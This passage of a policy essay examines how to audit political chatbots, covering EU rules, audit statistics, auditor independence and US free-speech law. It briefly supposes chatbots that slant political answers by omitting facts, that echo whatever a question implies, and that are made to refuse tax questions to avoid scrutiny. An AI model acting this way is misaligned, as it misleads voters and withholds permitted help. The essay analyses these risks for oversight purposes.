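Suppose a chatbot tells a Dutch voter to choose the PVV and gives a reason, such as the party's policy on housing. None of the EU rules described so far would require anyone to check that reason. Article 5 doesn't obviously apply, because the chatbot may be wrong without using a manipulative technique. Article 50 requires that the voter know she is talking to a chatbot, which she does. The advertising rules require the sponsor to be named, but here there is no sponsor. The code of practice covers the model's capacity to manipulate large populations, and its term "strategic distortion" doesn't fit an unintended bias well.

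The AI Act's "high-risk" category comes closest. It includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote, and their providers will have to document how they work, manage their risks and make them suitably accurate. The authority wants chatbots that give voting advice to meet these requirements, but they weren't yet in force in December 2026. The category also depends on what a system is intended for. A site such as keus.nl might fall into it, whereas ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that people happen to ask about elections. Heerma made a similar distinction in his answer, saying that national law gave him too little basis to regulate the use of other chatbots as voting aids.

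The EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk voting aids carry out the required assessment themselves, so outsiders wouldn't necessarily test these aids. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations make about them with high-risk AI, such as refusing a loan. That right wouldn't help a voter who is advised to vote for a party, because the recommendation isn't a decision about her.

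The authority's own test didn't cover chatbots' reasons either. It recorded which party came first, and a chatbot can name the right party for a bad reason. For example, it might tell a voter that a party supports free buses when its manifesto doesn't mention them. Such claims would be easier to check than most of what chatbots say about politics, because parties publish their manifestos. A tester could give a chatbot the opinions of 100 invented voters, collect every statement it made about a party and compare each one with that party's manifesto. StemWijzer and Kieskompas already base their results on positions that anyone can look up.

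Heerma, the Dutch interior minister, wrote in a letter, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (July 2026), that the government's role still needed clarifying and that he was looking into it with experts and the data protection authority. In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice, so officials there need to establish only that a chatbot recommended a candidate, without judging its reasons. Erikson thinks the ban goes too far because a chatbot can explain an election to people who would never read a manifesto.

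## Who should do the checking, and would it threaten free speech?

If chatbots are allowed to keep answering political questions, someone has to check their answers, and whoever does so gains some influence over what people hear.

Suppose an audit of a popular chatbot finds that people who discuss with it whether to raise the top rate of income tax become 2 points more favourable to the rise, on a 0–100 scale, than people who chat about travel. The chatbot's claims are accurate, and nobody has told it to persuade.

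### What two points can show

If the audit was a randomised trial, the auditor may conclude that the conversations changed opinions, but the size of the change is less certain. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a 2-point effect requires 882 people in each group if researchers also ask for opinions beforehand. With groups of that size, an estimate of 2 points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.4 points.

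The auditor can't yet conclude that the chatbot is biased, because a fair conversation can also change average opinion. If the top rate of income tax starts at £100,000, someone who earns £101,000 pays it on only £1,000, but some people think it applies to the whole income. A chatbot that explains this will probably make a few people less hostile to raising that rate, and it would be odd to count that as a fault.

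Accurate claims don't prove that the chatbot is unbiased either. It might mention the extra revenue in 90 per cent of its answers but mention in only 10 per cent the risk that high earners will move abroad. The auditor could check for this by listing the facts that each side considers important and counting how often the chatbot mentions them. The auditor could also have people ask the chatbot whether the rate should stay where it is. If opinion then moves the other way, the chatbot is probably agreeing with whatever the question implies.

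The chatbot's effect can also be compared with how opinion shifts among people who have heard both sides. The polls behind *DeliberationBench* include five proposals on tax reform, so this comparison already exists for some questions. If a deliberative poll had also moved opinion 2 points in the same direction, the chatbot's effect would look harmless. If the poll had moved opinion 3 points the other way, the 5-point gap would need explaining. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating such gaps one at a time, including how the chatbot and the deliberation each influenced people.

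The auditor should also say how much the effect matters. If 5 per cent of 10 million users discuss the tax, the chatbot moves 500,000 people by an average of 2 points. In the follow-up to the experiments with champion debaters, about a seventh of the AI's effect was left after five to ten months. If this effect fades as quickly, about 0.3 points will be left after the same time. That could still matter in a very close referendum, but it is a weak reason to keep a chatbot off the market.

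### Four ways to organise the checking

The least intrusive option is for developers to do the testing and publish the results, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. A developer has the logs and knows its own instructions, so it could find the effect on tax opinions more easily than anyone else. But it could also leave tax out of its tests, or stop testing after an embarrassing result. It would have less freedom to do so if it announced its topics and methods in advance and promised to publish whatever it found.

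A stronger rule would give independent researchers access to the chatbot's standard instructions, a version that stays fixed during a trial, and totals from the logs. Several teams could then study the tax question and find each other's mistakes. They would also need protection from lawsuits. Elon Musk's company X sued two non-profit groups that had collected tweets to study hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one appeals judge doubted whether the groups could be liable for publishing true information. But a small charity may have to pay lawyers for years even if it wins.

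Audits could instead be compulsory for chatbots above a certain size, or for those with a political purpose, such as the ones campaigns run. A threshold of 5 million users would cover the chatbot in the tax case, which the political rule would miss because nobody has told that chatbot to argue for anything. If a lobby group's chatbot had only 50,000 well-chosen users, it would fall below the size threshold, but the political rule would cover it. However, somebody would have to decide whether a housing charity's chatbot about rents is political. Under either rule, auditors could be limited to publishing a report alongside the developer's reply, with no power to order changes.

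The most demanding option is to require developers to get a licence before release, but the pass mark would be hard to set. Suppose a regulator tests a chatbot on 50 political topics and refuses a licence if any test shows a statistically significant effect on users' views. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, a chatbot with no influence on anyone would pass all 50 only about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). The regulator could demand stronger evidence before refusing a licence, but it would then miss more real effects. Even without a false alarm, a chatbot could fail because it changed people's views by helpfully explaining tax bands.

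### Who would make a good auditor?

The people who audit the chatbot should be independent of its developer, but on a tax question they should also be independent of the people who set taxes. No candidate does well on everything:

| Auditor | Independence | Competence | Route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| State body | From developers, but not from the government | Can pay for large trials and specialists | Ministers control its budget and appointments |
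| Accredited firm | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Good at repeating a fixed procedure | Leniency wins the next contract |
| University consortium | Good, unless developers fund it | Strong on experiments, often slow | Developers give access to friendly researchers |
| Rival advocates | From the developer, but each has a side | Know which facts are missing, but can rarely run trials | Donors can pay for attacks on a competitor |

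The UK AI Security Institute shows that a state body can do this work well. But a finance minister who wanted the higher rate might prefer not to publish the tax finding, and the minister's opponents would have reason to doubt a report that found nothing. An accredited firm has a different problem, because it could lose a client by reporting bad news. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning firms to developers and paying them from a common fund.

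Advocates on opposing sides could be useful checkers, even though nobody expects them to be fair. A taxpayers' association would quickly notice if the chatbot left out the risk of emigration, and an anti-poverty charity would notice if it left out what the revenue could pay for. A university researcher with no stake in the tax might miss both omissions. Each group also has a reason to challenge the other's complaints.

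It would probably be best to divide the work. Before the trial, the two groups would agree on a list of facts that a good answer might mention, and publish any disagreement about the list. A university team would run the trial and count the facts. A state body would have the legal power to require access, but no say in whether the answers were good. The two groups, which have strong views on tax, would have no legal power over the chatbot. This would be slower than hiring one firm, so it makes most sense for the largest chatbots.

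### Six objections

Several common objections are much stronger against a licence than against lighter forms of scrutiny:

| Objection | Published tests | Researcher access | Triggered audits | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners have a right to hear arguments | No | No | If auditors can order changes | Yes |
| Adults don't need protection from reasons | No | No | If auditors can order changes | Yes |
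| Officials would rule on contested truths | No | No | If there is a pass mark | Yes |
| Costs favour large firms | Slightly | Slightly | Less with a size threshold | Yes |
| Auditors' verdicts need checking too | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Useful persuasion would be lost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row is more complicated under American law, because requiring developers to publish something restricts their freedom of speech in a different way.

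### The right to hear a bad argument

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power over speech, and courts have read it as protecting listeners as well as speakers. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans therefore have a right to encounter ideas from any source and judge them for themselves. On this view, the chatbot's users should decide whether its case for a higher tax is any good. He also argues that developers, like editors, make protected choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and build its guardrails.

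Two Supreme Court decisions help his argument. One is *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), in which the Court ruled against Vermont's restrictions on drug companies' marketing to doctors. Vermont said the marketing led doctors to prescribe expensive brands. Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, quotes the Court's reasoning that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it." An American law against chatbots that are too persuasive would have to overcome that reasoning. The Court also applied heightened scrutiny because the Vermont law burdened particular speakers and particular content. That could be a problem for audits triggered by a political purpose. A size threshold also singles out speakers, but it doesn't depend on what they talk about.

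The other decision, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it isn't the government's job "to decide what counts as the right balance of private expression", according to AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas*. If her reasoning applies to chatbots, the government could not order the developer to reduce the 2 points to zero.

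It isn't settled whether her reasoning applies, because no appeal court has decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports. The judge accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the case settled in January 2026 without an appeal. That October, a widow argued in another federal case that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that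 killed her husband (Capriel (2026), *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

The digital rights group EFF warns that if chatbots' output had no free-speech protection, the government could ban chatbots for criticising it. This is a strong argument against licensing, even for someone who doubts that a chatbot's output counts as speech. An official who can refuse a licence over slanted answers about tax can also refuse one over answers that embarrass the government. American courts are especially hostile to rules that require people to get official permission before they speak.

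The objection has little force against researchers who test a chatbot and publish what they find. They don't stop anyone from seeing the chatbot's arguments, and its users have a right to hear the researchers too. Constitutional protection also doesn't rule out every regulation. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, says the key question is what a rule is meant to do and how enforcing it would affect speech. A rule that gives researchers access to a chatbot is meant to reveal what it does, while a licence determines whether people may use it.

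### Can the state make a company publish its results?

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, including companies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts use for compelled disclosure:

- Strict scrutiny is the default, and few laws survive it. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.
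- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

The main test case for AI is AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop it. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, because the summaries would help customers compare products and so probably counted as commercial speech. Extracts from his ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he saw no sign the law was meant to influence the models' output. But he applied intermediate scrutiny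 and thought xAI might still win later.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI in its challenge to California's AI disclosure law could threaten other disclosure rules, including those in Illinois's SB 315. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case on 18 November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

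Some free-speech advocates defend these laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have broad latitude to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. This is the best reply to xAI, because customers need to know something about a chatbot to judge it for themselves.

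A decision about climate reporting suggests what a state could require AI developers to publish. On 9 November the same appeal court ruled 2–1 that California may require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But the state probably can't require them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or to make subjective predictions about climate risks, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). By analogy, California might be able to make a developer publish "average support rose by 2 points" but not "our chatbot favours higher taxes". A developer could still challenge a requirement to publish the number by arguing that its customers' opinions are like its customers' emissions.

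The subject may also matter. In 2024 the same court blocked a Californian law that required social media companies to report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation, partly because these topics are politically contested. Tax might also count as politically contested. But a New York judge upheld a similar law in August 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk's X Suit Against New York Over Hate-Speech Data Dismissed*.

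Researchers who publish their own findings avoid this problem, since nobody is forcing the developer to say anything. So researcher access may be easier to defend on free speech grounds than published tests, even though it is more intrusive. Developers could still object that access exposes trade secrets, as xAI does about its training data.

### Protecting adults from reasons

A user who changes her mind about tax after reading accurate claims may have responded sensibly, and it would be condescending to keep the chatbot from her until it stopped having this effect. Philosophers use the term "epistemic paternalism" for interfering with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge or understanding. A licence meant to protect people from persuasion fits this description well. Bondy (2024) tries to define the term more carefully in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*

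Publishing an audit of a chatbot's arguments doesn't interfere with a user's inquiry. McKenna quotes John Stuart Mill's view that a person who knows only his own side of a case knows little even of that side. A report that lists what the chatbot tends to leave out gives the user some of the other side, and she remains free to find it unconvincing.

The developer can also be paternalistic, by managing people's inquiry for them: choosing which facts about tax they see so that they reach the view it considers correct. The philosopher George Tsai thinks that even rational persuasion can be troublingly paternalistic. Bondy replies that Tsai's main example falls short of ideal rational persuasion. Either way, respect for adults' judgment is a reason to let them find out how a chatbot selects its facts.

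### Officials and contested truths

A vague rule gives a lot of power to whoever applies it. California's new law on companion chatbots requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop them giving minors "excessive praise or flattery", and the free-speech group FIRE asks in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* what counts as excessive. Defining a balanced answer about tax would be at least as hard, because economists disagree about how many high earners would work less or move abroad if taxes rose. An official who marks down an answer for omitting one estimate has effectively decided that the estimate deserves attention.

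An auditor who sets no pass mark can avoid much of this. The auditor could report, for example, that 90 per cent of answers mention revenue and 10 per cent mention emigration, without saying what the percentages should be. Someone still has to choose which facts to count. It is better for rival groups to argue about that choice in public than for one official to make it, and a bad choice does less damage if the audit has no automatic consequences.

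### Who checks the checkers?

The audit is also an attempt to change what people believe. A headline such as "Chatbot pushes higher taxes" could change more minds than the chatbot did. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about partisan bias made ChatGPT less persuasive even though the researchers had told it to be truthful. A careless or dishonest auditor could therefore discredit an accurate chatbot. Audit results could sway people under all four designs, including when a developer announces that its own tests found no bias.

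Auditors need checking too, but the chain of checkers can end at a reasonable point if outsiders can test an auditor more easily than they can test a chatbot. The auditor can publish its questions, transcripts and anonymous results so that others can repeat the analysis. Outsiders can also test the auditor on cases with known answers. For example, someone could prepare 20 chatbots, secretly instruct about half of them to favour one side of a tax question, and ask the auditor to identify which ones. An auditor that guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. People could then judge the auditor by its results, without having to be persuaded by its report. The test wouldn't show that the auditor can recognise a fair answer when experts disagree, so the auditor should claim less in those cases.

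### Costs and lost persuasion

At £3 per participant, a trial that can detect a 2-point effect costs about £5,300, and separate trials on 50 topics cost about £265,000. That is a tiny expense for a company with billions in revenue, but more than half the revenue of a start-up that earns £500,000. Under a licensing scheme, the start-up would have to pay before it had any customers. Large firms might welcome a rule that kept such competitors out. For compulsory audits, exempting small firms and charging the rest a levy in proportion to revenue would solve most of this problem. If researchers were given access instead, public funds could pay for the trials, although even a small developer would have to spend some time helping the researchers.

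A harder problem is that companies may respond to any scrutiny by making their chatbots less useful. If a 2-point effect brings bad publicity, a company's safest option is a chatbot that refuses to discuss tax or answers vaguely. Meta and Alphabet did something similar when they stopped taking political adverts in the EU. Chatbot users would lose the explanation of tax bands, and on other subjects they might lose the arguments that talk people out of conspiracy theories. All four designs carry this risk, since even voluntary tests can embarrass a company.

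Auditors can reduce this problem by measuring what people learned as well as how their opinions changed. A short quiz before and after the conversation could show, for example, that 30 per cent more people understood how the top rate works. A chatbot that didn't change opinions would then look less impressive if its users had also learned nothing. Auditors should also report how often the chatbot refused to answer.

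### What should follow from the tax finding

The auditor should publish the 2-point estimate, its margin of error, the version of the chatbot and how often each fact appeared. The auditor should also state that the claims were accurate and that the effect alone doesn't establish bias. The developer should be able to reply in the same document, and another team should repeat the trial before anyone treats the estimate as settled.

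What happens next depends on the cause. If people are simply learning how tax bands work, the developer has nothing to fix. If the chatbot usually omits the risk of emigration, the developer should explain why or change the answers, and users can take the developer's response into account. A regulator has a much stronger case for stepping in if a paying sponsor requested the omission, because it can act on the hidden sponsorship without deciding what the right tax rate is.

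The auditor should commit to all this before seeing the result. A 2-point effect against the higher rate should lead to the same report, opportunity to reply and follow-up questions as a 2-point effect in favor of it.
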